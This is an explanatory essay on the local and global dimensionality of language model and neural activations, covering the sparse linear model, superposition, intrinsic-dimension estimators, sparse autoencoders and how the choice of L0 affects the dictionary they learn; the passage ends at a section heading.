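# Local and Global Dimensionality of Sparse Neural Representations, and What They Say About the Number of Features

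## What do local and global dimension mean, and what is being counted?

Each layer of a neural network turns what it receives into a list of d numbers, where d is the layer's width. Researchers treat this list as the coordinates of a point, so each input to the network corresponds to a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. In a language model, the input is a token (a word or part of a word) together with the text before it. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers and a width of 4,096. Each token therefore corresponds to one point per layer, with 4,096 coordinates.

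A large sample of text gives a cloud of such points, and the dimensionality of a representation describes the shape of this cloud, either near one point or as a whole. The local dimension is the number of independent directions in which the activity can vary near a given point. The global linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace (a line, a plane, or their equivalent in more dimensions) that contains the whole cloud. The two are equal if the cloud is a flat slab. If it is a curve that winds through space, or a collection of flat pieces at different angles, the local dimension can be tiny while the global one is close to d.

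People who try to interpret neural networks usually want to know how many separate properties of the input the layer represents. This third number, n, is a count rather than a dimension. Nobody can read n directly off a trained network, but both dimensions can be measured, at least in principle, so it is tempting to use them as evidence about n.

### The sparse linear model

A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents, for instance that the text mentions a dog. This is hard to make precise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second counts the properties that humans understand, but a network that predicts protein folding might discover a chemical structure for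 which people have no concept yet. The third, which they preferred but conceded is slightly circular, counts the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The number of features, n, is unlimited under the first definition, depends on what people understand under the second, and depends on a network that nobody has built under the third.

The basic model sets this difficulty aside and supposes that there is some definite list of n features. Feature number i has a fixed direction wᵢ in activation space and, on any given input, a strength fᵢ. The activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

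h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Wf

Here W is the d × n matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. On most inputs, nearly all the strengths are zero. The features with nonzero strength on an input form its support, and their number is its L0. The form of the model that fits best here comes from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026), where at most k features are active on one input, no strength is negative, and the sum need only approximate h. Other papers use these letters differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses d for the number of features and m for the width, while Elhage and colleagues use n for the number of features and m for the width.

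"Linear" describes only how a feature is added to the activation. A network may need very nonlinear computation to detect that a passage is sarcastic, but in this model, sarcasm then adds a multiple of one vector to the activation. This may be too simple, since *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and other recent work allow a feature to occupy a small subspace of its own.

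If n is no greater than d, all the directions can be perpendicular, and one can read each feature's strength without interference from the others. If n exceeds d, some directions must overlap. Superposition means using overlapping directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions. The overlap causes interference. Projecting h onto wᵢ to read feature i also picks up a contribution from every other active feature, equal to that feature's strength times the inner product of the two directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore includes two conditions in its formal definition of superposition: each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, and a single decoder can still recover every feature's strength to a stated accuracy. Without the second condition, a layer could count as representing any number of features, even if their strengths could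 not be recovered.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition is one explanation, but Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees also makes both neurons respond to both features, with no overlap and no loss of information. Such a rotation doesn't change the local dimension, the global dimension, or n.

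Why should having few active features make room for more of them? Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives an informal argument by volume. A layer has to keep apart all the combinations of features that actually occur. If n features can combine in every possible way, the number of combinations grows exponentially with n, and a layer of d binary neurons has room for only d such features. If most combinations never occur, they leave holes in the space, and the layer can use the holes for other features. (The exact conditions for getting the features back out depend on how the directions overlap and on the decoder.)

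In a trained network neither W nor f is known. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. Its two steps, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes them in slightly different symbols, are

z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder turns the activation h into a longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and the nonlinearity σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining latents to give ĥ, an approximation of h. A standard training objective penalises the approximation error and the total size of the latents, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. After training, the columns of W_d are a learned dictionary, and the number of nonzero entries in z is the autoencoder's own L0.

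The researcher picks the length of z before training starts, so it would be a mistake to treat that length as n. Using sparse autoencoders also presupposes what one would like to test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as motivated by the hypothesis that activations are sparse combinations of many more meaningful directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) builds a measure of superposition from autoencoder latents and advises treating the result as a proxy for complexity, not a literal count of features.

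### Three rays in a plane

The smallest case in which the numbers come apart has two neurons and three features. Take three arrows of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Exactly one feature is active on each input, with a strength t anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of the three features is active equally often. The activation is t times the active feature's arrow, so the data form three rays that meet at the origin.

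L0 is 1 because one feature is active at a time. The local dimension is also 1, because from any point on a ray the activity can only move outwards or inwards along that ray. The origin is an exception, but an input almost never lands there when strengths vary continuously. The three rays fit in a plane but not on a single line, so the global linear dimension is 2. The number of features is 3.

The overlap causes no error in this example when only one feature is active. Each pair of arrows has inner product −1/2, so if feature 1 is active with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0. Recovery is exact at every strength, as Shi and colleagues note, but it depends on sparsity. If all three features are active with the same strength, the arrows cancel, and the activation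 is the same as when no feature is active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem with arrows that stand for red, green and blue. Adding equal amounts of all three does not change the activation, so a dark red made of one third red has the same representation as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three may be present, every colour that can be represented has its own point again, but salmon and white are no longer available.

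Networks also learn the three-arrow arrangement on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and recover synthetic sparse features, then computed what fraction of a dimension each feature received. For a unit arrow, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of its squared inner products with all the arrows, including itself. In the triangle, each feature receives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3, so the three together account for the plane's two dimensions. In the trained networks, features clustered at 2/3, at 1/2 (pairs of opposite arrows), and at several other fractions.

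Small changes to the set-up show how loosely the numbers hang together.

| Case | Width | L0 | Local dimension | Global linear dimension | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rays, one active, strength varies | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Three rays, one active, strength always 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Three rays, two active, strengths vary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A hundred rays, one active, strength varies | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
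| Two opposite rays, one active, strength varies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

L0 and the local dimension agree in the first row but not in the second, where the data shrink to three isolated points. In the third row, the features are harder to see in the data. If each pair of features is active equally often, with independent strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the points fill a regular hexagon at uniform density. The rays are no longer visible in the interior, and only the hexagon's outline hints at them. In the fourth row, n grows by a factor of 33, but none of the dimensions change.

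The last row depends on a convention. Two features that point in opposite directions and are never active together trace out a line, and so does one feature whose strength can be negative. The local and global dimensions are therefore the same whether the layer represents "hot" and "cold" separately or a single "temperature". If we require strengths to be nonnegative, we count two features.

The participation ratio is a softer version of the global count. It is computed from the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which give the variance along each principal axis. The ratio is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the three rays, with t spread evenly, both eigenvalues are 1/6 and the participation ratio is exactly 2. If feature 1 is instead active on 90% of inputs and the other two on 5% each, the eigenvalues become about 0.128 and 0.025, and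 the ratio drops to about 1.4, although the data still span the whole plane and there are still three features. The participation ratio therefore depends on how often and how strongly the directions are active, as well as on how many there are.

### What large models are supposed to look like

Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise the expected picture for realistic networks as a chain of inequalities in which the number of active features (k) is far below the number of neurons (d), which is far below the number of features (n), which is far below the number of ways to choose up to k active features out of n. Even 1,000 features with at most three active allow about 167 million patterns. For language models, *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives rough magnitudes of thousands of dimensions per layer and millions of concepts that the network seems to represent, with only a few active at any moment.

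The width d is a design choice, so it is known exactly. The two main inequalities, k ≪ d and d ≪ n, entered the literature as assumptions, and the last inequality follows from them. Elhage and colleagues list both as assumptions when they describe their synthetic data. They argue that these are plausible because most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and a huge number of properties might be useful to represent. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also assume that a sparse dictionary exists and then examine what follows.

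The toy experiments add evidence that the second inequality can follow from the first. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions and five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. The width was 2 throughout, so the number of features it represented depended entirely on how sparse they were. This seems to me to be evidence that superposition is natural for a small network to learn, and much weaker evidence about language models, where nobody gave the network a list of features. Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear what would generalise.

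### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

Neuroscientists arrived at the same distinction from recordings of brain activity, but use different names. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call the number of recorded neurons the ambient dimension, which corresponds to d. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the flat space that the activity spans. In practice, they measure it as the number of principal components needed to reach some share of the variance, often 80%. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to specify where the activity lies on its surface.

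The standard example is a ring. One angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1 however it sits in space. A flat ring has embedding dimension 2, and a warped one has 3 or more. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a similar case in recordings of head-direction cells in mice. The activity forms a ring, position on the ring follows the direction of the animal's head, and the ring is so twisted that its embedding dimension is much larger than 1. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information the neurons encode, and the embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes that information.

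Results from the two measures have often seemed to conflict. From the early 2000s, many laboratories reported that a handful of components could explain most of the activity in a neural circuit, but more recent recordings from mice suggest that nearly all the neurons are needed. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that there is probably no disagreement, because activity can be high-dimensional and low-dimensional at once. A printed sheet of paper folded into an origami crane is still two-dimensional, and one has to unfold it to read the text, but describing the wings takes three dimensions. His best example is a recording of more than 100 grid cells, which help a rat keep track of where it is. Their activity lay mostly in a flat space of about six dimensions, and within that space it formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is two-dimensional. Perich considers all three numbers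 valid answers to how many dimensions the activity has, and none of them the best.

The meanings of these terms vary between papers. In work on machine learning, "embedding dimension" often means the raw number of coordinates, and Osman and colleagues use it that way. Their "local" and "global" both refer to intrinsic dimension, estimated from distances between neighbouring points, and neither is the global linear dimension. With 100 samples of each noun, a neighbourhood of 64 points can stay inside the cluster for one noun, which they call the local regime. At 256 points, the estimate depends on distances to other nouns, which they call the global regime.

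The true global linear dimension is never smaller than the local dimension, because a flat space cannot contain a patch with more dimensions than itself. Estimates of the two can still come out in the opposite order. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports that on coherent text the participation ratio was lower than a nonlinear estimate of intrinsic dimension, possibly because the directions it counted covered only 60 to 80% of the variance.

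The ring and the three rays both have local dimension 1 and global linear dimension 2, but for different reasons. The ring is one curved piece. The rays are straight, and the data need a second dimension only because different inputs use different rays. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) states that the intrinsic dimension bounds the number of relevant variables that a population of neurons directly encodes. This is reasonable for a single smooth surface, since two coordinates cannot carry three independent continuous variables. It fails as an upper bound for the three rays, which have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but three features. The paper's abstract instead refers to the minimum number of encoded variables, which is consistent with the three rays.

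If the sparse linear model is right, a language model's activations look much more like the rays than the ring, but with a vast number of flat pieces instead of three. The local dimension would then depend on the few features active at once, the global linear dimension could not exceed d, and n might be far larger than both. Which of these numbers, if any, limits n or can be used to determine it?

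## Is the local dimension the same as the number of active features, and can it be measured?

In the three-ray example, L0 and the local dimension agreed when the active feature's strength varied, and disagreed when it was always 1. To see when they agree in general, take all the inputs that have the same support S, and let W_S be the matrix that keeps only the k columns of W for the features in S. On each of these inputs, the activation is

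h = W_S f_S

where f_S lists the k nonzero strengths. All these points lie in the span of the k columns. This is a flat subspace through the origin, and its dimension is the rank of W_S. (Strengths are nonnegative, so the points fill only a wedge of the subspace, but the wedge has the same dimension.) Another support gives another subspace. The whole dataset therefore lies on a union of subspaces, with one flat piece for each support that occurs.

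### How L0 and the local dimension come apart

If the k strengths vary continuously and independently, activity can change in every direction within its piece, and the local dimension equals the rank of W_S. The rank is k when none of the k directions is a linear combination of the others, as is usual when k is far below d. The rank cannot exceed d, so when all three arrows in the plane are active at independent strengths, L0 is 3 but the local dimension is 2.

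If every feature is either off or on at one fixed strength, each set of active features gives an isolated point, and the local dimension is 0 however large k is. A feature for whether a token is inside quotation marks might be binary in this way.

Strengths can also depend on one another. Suppose that ten features are active on a film review, and that the reviewer's enthusiasm and the formality of the prose together determine all ten strengths. Two numbers then specify the activation, so the local dimension is at most 2, while L0 is 10. In general, if q variables determine the strengths smoothly, the local dimension is the rank of W_S J, where J is the k × q matrix of derivatives of the strengths with respect to those variables. This rank is at most q. (The piece may then be curved instead of flat, even though each feature is still one straight direction.)

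A feature that is active at the same strength on every input adds the same vector to every activation. This shifts the activations without changing their positions relative to each other, so the feature increases L0 by 1 but doesn't change the local dimension.

Noise, by contrast, raises the local dimension. If every coordinate contains a little independent noise, the points spread out in all d directions around their pieces, so the local dimension is strictly speaking d. In practice, the measured dimension depends on the scale. At distances well below the size of the noise, the cloud is d-dimensional. At distances above the noise but below the typical feature strength, it looks like a single flat piece. At larger distances, a neighborhood includes points from several pieces. The useful middle range may not exist if the weakest features are about as strong as the noise.

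Without noise, each piece has dimension at most rank W_S, and so at most L0. The local dimension at a point can still exceed that point's L0, because the cloud around it can include other pieces. If strengths can be arbitrarily close to zero, an input on which only feature 1 is active has neighbours on which feature 2 is also weakly active. The cloud around that input is then two-dimensional, although its L0 is 1. A true local dimension of 10 therefore implies that at least ten features are active on some inputs arbitrarily close to the point, but it puts no upper limit on L0.

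### Estimating dimension from distances

Researchers don't observe the pieces directly, so they estimate the local dimension, D, from a finite sample of activations. Most methods use the fact that the number of points within distance r of a given point grows as r^D. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this into a maximum-likelihood estimator. Let r_j(i) be the distance from point i to its j-th nearest neighbour, and use m neighbours of each of N points. If the points are evenly dense around point i, the logarithm of r_m(i)/r_j(i), averaged over the m − 1 closer neighbours, has expected value 1/D. Averaging over all the points as well and inverting gives the estimate:

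D̂ = [ (1 / (N(m − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( r_m(i) / r_j(i) ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to m − 1

TwoNN, short for two nearest neighbours, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ to the closest two points. If the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, the ratio of these distances follows a Pareto distribution:

P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−D)

On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, compared with about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. If F(x) is the share of points for which the ratio of these two distances is at most x, then −log(1 − F(x)) = D log x, where D is the dimension. Plotting −log(1 − F(x)) against log x therefore gives a straight line through the origin with slope D.

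Local principal component analysis (PCA) takes the principal-component count that neuroscientists use for the embedding dimension and applies it to only the m nearest neighbours of a point. On a flat piece without noise, the covariance eigenvalues after the D-th are exactly zero, so the count is easy. On real data, the count depends on the chosen share of variance, and curvature inflates it. The count can never exceed m − 1.

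Papers usually report a single number for a whole dataset, but if it is calculated only from distances between close neighbours, it is an average of local dimensions rather than a global dimension. For the three rays, it would be about 1, not 2, with a large enough sample. *Less is More* (2025) makes the locality explicit by applying TwoNN only within a token's 128 nearest neighbours, then averaging the results over tokens.

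### Why near neighbours mislead for sparse codes

These estimators assume that a point and its nearest neighbours lie on the same piece. This is almost never true for a sparse code with many features. There are about 10^146 possible sets of 50 active features (supports) out of 16,384. If all supports were equally likely, a sample of 100 million tokens would contain about 5 × 10^15 pairs, and the chance that any pair shared a support would be around 10^−130. Two supports chosen at random share only 0.15 features on average.

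Some real features are more common than others, and two passages on the same subject share many features, so real neighbours are more alike than this. But if two activations differ in even a few active features, the vector between them points out of both pieces, and its length depends on which features differ as well as on how feature strengths vary within a piece.

A simple calculation shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose all 16,384 directions are perpendicular, 50 random features are active at a time, and every strength is exactly 1. The data are then isolated points, so the true local dimension is 0. Two activations that share s features are √(2(50 − s)) apart, so most pairs, which share none, are exactly 10 apart. In a sample of 60,000, a point's nearest neighbour usually shares three or four features with it and is 9.6 or 9.7 away. The second nearest is usually either at the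 same distance or about 1% further. The formulas convert ratios this close to 1 into a very high dimension. With two neighbours for each point, the maximum-likelihood estimate is above 200, although L0 is only 50. If the strengths varied, the estimate would change but would still mainly reflect how supports overlap.

Collecting more data does not help much. Even if all the samples lay on one 50-dimensional piece, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour would take 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many samples. Neighbour-based estimates also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high and the sample is limited, so the errors are not all in the same direction.

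Methods that don't rely on neighbours can also be inaccurate. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate images of handwritten digits from 16 random numbers, so the images have at most 16 dimensions. Two estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, gave 106 and 170. For the original digit images, whose true dimension is unknown, published estimates range from 10 to over 100.

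### What researchers have measured in language models

Published values for language models come from several kinds of point cloud. In *Less is More*, each cloud mixes tokens from thousands of passages. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate cloud for each text, made of the last-layer activations of its tokens. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) studies input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before it processes any context.

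| Source | Points | Sample | Estimator | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | RoBERTa-base, last layer, dialogue text | 60,000 tokens | TwoNN within 128 neighbours | Median near 7 |
| *Less is More* | BERT-base, last layer, dialogue text | 60,000 tokens | TwoNN within 128 neighbours | Mean 9.94; 7.25 after one epoch of fine-tuning |
| Pedashenko and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and RoBERTa-base, last layer | 172,750 texts of at least 150 tokens, one cloud each | Four estimators compared | Mostly 5 to 15 |
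| Robinson and colleagues | GPT-2, input embeddings | 50,257 tokens | Growth of point count with radius | Median 389 at small radius, 14 at larger radius |
| Robinson and colleagues | Mistral-7B, input embeddings | 32,016 tokens | Growth of point count with radius | Median 48 at small radius, 6 at larger radius |

The values for activations in context are very low compared with RoBERTa-base's width of 768, but I would not read them as counts of anything. *Less is More* treats its averages as relative because they depend on the sample and the neighbourhood size, and it advises against comparing them between architectures. TwoNN is accurate only if the points are scattered evenly over a surface of uniform dimension. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of RoBERTa's activations raised the estimate by more than 1.

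Changes in the estimate within one model seem more informative than its absolute values, and the following two results hold even if those values are wrong. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on a set of dialogues, its local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues from the same set but hardly changed on Wikipedia or Reddit text. In a small network learning modular addition, the local dimension on the training data began to drop at about the time the network started getting unseen sums right.

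The range of 5 to 15 in Pedashenko and colleagues' study partly reflects how they selected the texts. They started with 261,758 texts and removed those that were short or for which the main estimator was unstable or gave a value outside 2 to 18 on any of the three models. The differences between genres are probably more reliable, since the genres ranked in nearly the same order on all three models. Scientific texts averaged about 7.5 to 8, encyclopedic and news texts 8 to 9, and fiction and opinion 9 to 10.5.

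They also looked for sparse autoencoder latents whose activity tracked the intrinsic dimension of a text. Latents for formal, academic structure correlated with it at around −0.3, and latents for emotional and personal writing correlated positively. These correlations concern which latents are active, not how many, so they don't show that intrinsic dimension measures the number of active features. The same study suggests a global linear dimension of about 60 for texts with a local dimension of about 10, because intrinsic dimension correlated most strongly with the share of variance that the first 60 or so principal components explain. This is weak evidence, since the correlation could peak there without the cloud having 60 dimensions.

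Robinson and colleagues show that the measured dimension depends strongly on the distance scale. They counted how many token embeddings lie within each distance of a given token, then plotted the count against the distance on logarithmic axes, so that the slope gives the dimension. The median for Llemma-7B was 4,096, the full width of the model, at small distances and 11 at larger ones. Mistral-7B has the same width and vocabulary, but its median at small distances was only 48. Each token has just one input embedding, so nobody can sample more points to settle which scale is right. In earlier work on such embeddings, some tokens had neighbourhoods of dimension 0.

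Their main claim is that the embeddings do not form a manifold, a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere. The local dimension varied widely, and between 33 and 68 tokens in each of the four models failed a strict statistical test for a smooth neighbourhood. A union of flat pieces would fail such a test, but so would many other shapes, and the test does not distinguish between them.

Results conflict on how the dimension changes from layer to layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a central phase of high intrinsic dimension in five models and on three datasets. They associate the high dimension with the first full linguistic abstraction of the input, and models in which the phase began earlier were better at predicting text. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang,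 Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the Levina–Bickel formula to Qwen3 as it solved school mathematics problems. They found that the dimension fell in the middle layers, and they associate the low dimension with abstraction.

Both results could be correct for their own data. Zhang and colleagues took one activation from each step of the written solutions, so some of a point's near neighbours may be other steps of the same solution. A set of activations drawn from unrelated texts has a different structure. But the conflict between the results makes it hard to infer from local dimension how many abstract features a layer uses.

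Sparse autoencoders often have an L0 in the dozens, meaning that they use dozens of latents on a token. This would be compatible with a local dimension of around 10 if many of the latents' strengths moved together or hardly varied. The estimates could also be too low, or a few strong directions could determine which points are neighbours. Distances alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The estimates do count against the simple model of equally strong features with random supports, which gave an estimate above 200 in the calculation above.

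### Choosing the local dimension instead of measuring it

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, built a model of activation space in which the local dimension is an input. They used a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides the space into overlapping regions and gives each region its own low-dimensional subspace. An activation in region j has the form

h = μⱼ + Aⱼz + ε

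where μⱼ is the centre of the region, Aⱼ is a matrix with d rows and R columns, z holds R coordinates that follow a normal distribution, and ε is independent noise in each neuron. The columns of Aⱼ span the region's subspace, so R is its dimension. Given an activation, the fitted model assigns a probability to each region, and in practice one region usually gets nearly all of it.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per mixture. They set R to 10 in every region of every mixture, which they describe as a practical tradeoff between capturing local variation and keeping training feasible, so the figure of 10 is not a finding about language models.

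Their reconstruction errors give some evidence on whether 10 local dimensions are enough. As a baseline, they replaced each activation with the nearest of the same number of cluster centres, without any local subspace. This gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture. The ten local dimensions therefore removed only about a quarter to a third of the error left by the centres alone, and most of the variation within a region lay outside its subspace. One would expect this if activations were sparse sums of many features, because 32,000 regions are too few to give every set of active features its own region, so each region would have to pool a huge number of flat pieces.

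Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations better than the mixtures in all settings, but their results support this only at layer 6 of Gemma and layer 22 of Llama, two of the four layers tested. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture had an error of 4.48, against 4.60 for the autoencoder. At layer 8 of Llama, the errors were 0.004 for the mixture and 0.023 for the autoencoder. Even the bare cluster centres beat the autoencoder there, so the result may be due more to that autoencoder than to local geometry.

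The regions are often easy to interpret. One region in Llama is centred on the word "National", and directions within it separate sports leagues from committees and congresses. Other regions cover a broad theme, such as film genres. A concept can also span several regions. Of the 670 regions that the team checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

The mixtures also did well in tests of whether their parts correspond to something the model uses, beating sparse autoencoders by 4 to 15 percentage points on all eight combinations of model and task. In these tests, a researcher swaps the part of an activation that supposedly carries one variable, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The team trained new, smaller mixtures for these tests, with 10 to 50 dimensions in each region. Facts about places seemed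 to depend mostly on which region an activation was in, because Gemma's scores on those tasks barely changed when the team used the centres alone. On multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the right answer, removing the local subspaces cut accuracy from 80% to 39%.

A single factor analyzer, which uses one subspace for the whole space, also fell short on that task. With the same number of dimensions, it got only 35%, though it matched the mixture on the facts about places. So at least one variable needed both a region and a direction within it. Steering means changing activations to push the model's output towards a concept. Moving activations towards a region's centre gave a median score roughly double that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma. On Llama the score was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any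 of these unsupervised methods.

Shafran and colleagues also report that, with each part weighted by its size, 96% of a typical mixture decomposition was interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. This comparison is less well controlled because a mixture decomposition has only two parts, the centre and the offset from it, while an autoencoder's has many. In addition, people judged the offsets from nearby examples, while a language model judged the autoencoder latents from short descriptions that third-party software had generated.

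The number of vectors in the mixture is not a count of features. With 32,000 regions, each with one centre and ten directions, the mixture contains 352,000 vectors, but the researcher chose both the number of regions and the number of directions. Rotating the ten directions within a region's subspace also leaves the fit exactly the same, so the individual directions have no special status.

### Can an autoencoder recover the pieces?

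An autoencoder can use different latents on different pieces, so it might measure local dimension better. Lu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for data on a union of manifolds, meaning a finite collection of smooth surfaces, possibly of different dimensions, each with a positive share of the data. Flat pieces are a special case. The theorem covers their hybrid model, VAEase, not the usual sparse autoencoder. VAEase is a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each latent a mean and a variance instead of a single value. The model then multiplies each latent by 1 minus its standard deviation, so latents containing only noise reach the decoder as approximately zero.

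Lu and colleagues show that if the dimensions of all the surfaces add up to no more than the number of latents, the best VAEase solutions reconstruct the data with vanishing error as the model's assumed output noise goes to zero. On almost every point of each surface, these solutions use exactly as many latents as the surface has dimensions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder could in principle do the same if its training penalised the exact number of active latents. But gradient descent needs a smooth substitute for that count, and the substitutes cause other problems. In one simplified setting, the ordinary autoencoder's loss can have 2^d local minima, while the VAEase loss has only one.

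The condition on the number of latents makes the theorem much less useful for superposition. If two of three features are active at a time, the data has three two-dimensional pieces, so the theorem requires six latents even though only three features generated the data. With 50 active features out of 16,384, it would require about 10^148 latents. The theorem suits data on a modest number of separate surfaces, whereas the sparse linear model builds a huge number of pieces from a shared dictionary. The theorem also guarantees only the number of active latents on each surface, not that those latents correspond to the features.

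Lu and colleagues tested the models on 500,000 points from three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents on the three subspaces, while three kinds of sparse autoencoder used between 7 and 11 per subspace. One of these sparse autoencoders could activate only four latents on any single point, the correct number, but it used 10, 10 and 7 across the subspaces because different points in the same subspace activated different latents. An autoencoder can therefore have the right L0 on every point without recovering the subspaces.

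No correct answer was available for about two million activations from a small Pythia language model with a width of 512. On these activations, two sparse autoencoders with different penalties averaged 38 and 58 latents, a third used 30, the number its designers had set in advance, and VAEase averaged 22.5 and had the lowest error of the four.

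## How many features does a language model use on one token?

Lu and colleagues trained four autoencoders on the same Pythia activations, so the differences in L0 between them, which exceeded a factor of two, came from the autoencoders. A reported L0 is usually an average over a sample of tokens, and its meaning depends on how training made most latents zero.

### How training sets L0

The older method is the penalty on the total size of the latents, a smooth substitute for their number. It is called an L1 penalty:

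loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active. Suppose the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and a latent with activation z represents a feature of strength f. Then (f − z)² + λz is smallest at z = f − λ/2, or at zero if f is below λ/2. Every active latent therefore understates its feature's strength by λ/2, a bias that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces to the same effect in Lasso regression. Features weaker than λ/2 are not counted.

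A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the others to zero, so its L0 is k, or a little less if fewer than k outputs are positive. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest outputs across a batch of b tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others, and the average, k, can be a fraction such as 1.8. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent under a sparsity penalty whose weight the researcher chooses.

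So a reported L0 of 50 may only be a setting the researchers chose. Researchers have mostly treated this as harmless. They train autoencoders at several values of L0, plot the reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the design with the lower curve. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026; first released in August 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that an autoencoder set to any other value learns the wrong directions.

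### Twenty features, five active at a time

The clearest example is in an accompanying forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*. It uses synthetic data with 20 perpendicular features. About five are active on an average input, so the true L0 is 5. Each of features 1 to 19 can occur without feature 0 but is more likely to occur with it, and the lower-numbered ones are more common. Each run trains a BatchTopK autoencoder with exactly 20 latents on 25 million samples, and only the autoencoder's L0 changes between runs.

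| Autoencoder's L0 | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 3 | Even more of feature 0 in the other latents; those for features 1 to 10 completely broken |
| 4 | Some of feature 0 in all the other latents; those for features 1 to 5 worst affected |
| 5 | All 20 features exactly |
| 6 | Some latents slightly wrong, in no systematic way |
| 8 | Most latents completely broken, still in no systematic way |

When L0 is too high, many dictionaries can rebuild the data perfectly, and nothing in the training objective favours the true one. When L0 is too low, the objective favours a wrong dictionary over the true one. For example, the correct autoencoder, trained at an L0 of 5, has a mean squared error of 0.53 when it can use only its four strongest latents. The incorrect autoencoder, trained at an L0 of 4, has a lower error of 0.42.

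The same thing happened in a larger test in *Sparse but Wrong*, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 11 learned every feature. One trained at 18 still learned many of them correctly, but at 5 every latent was contaminated. The contaminated autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same L0, so a plot of error against L0 would favor the wrong dictionary.

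### Why wrong directions can give a lower error

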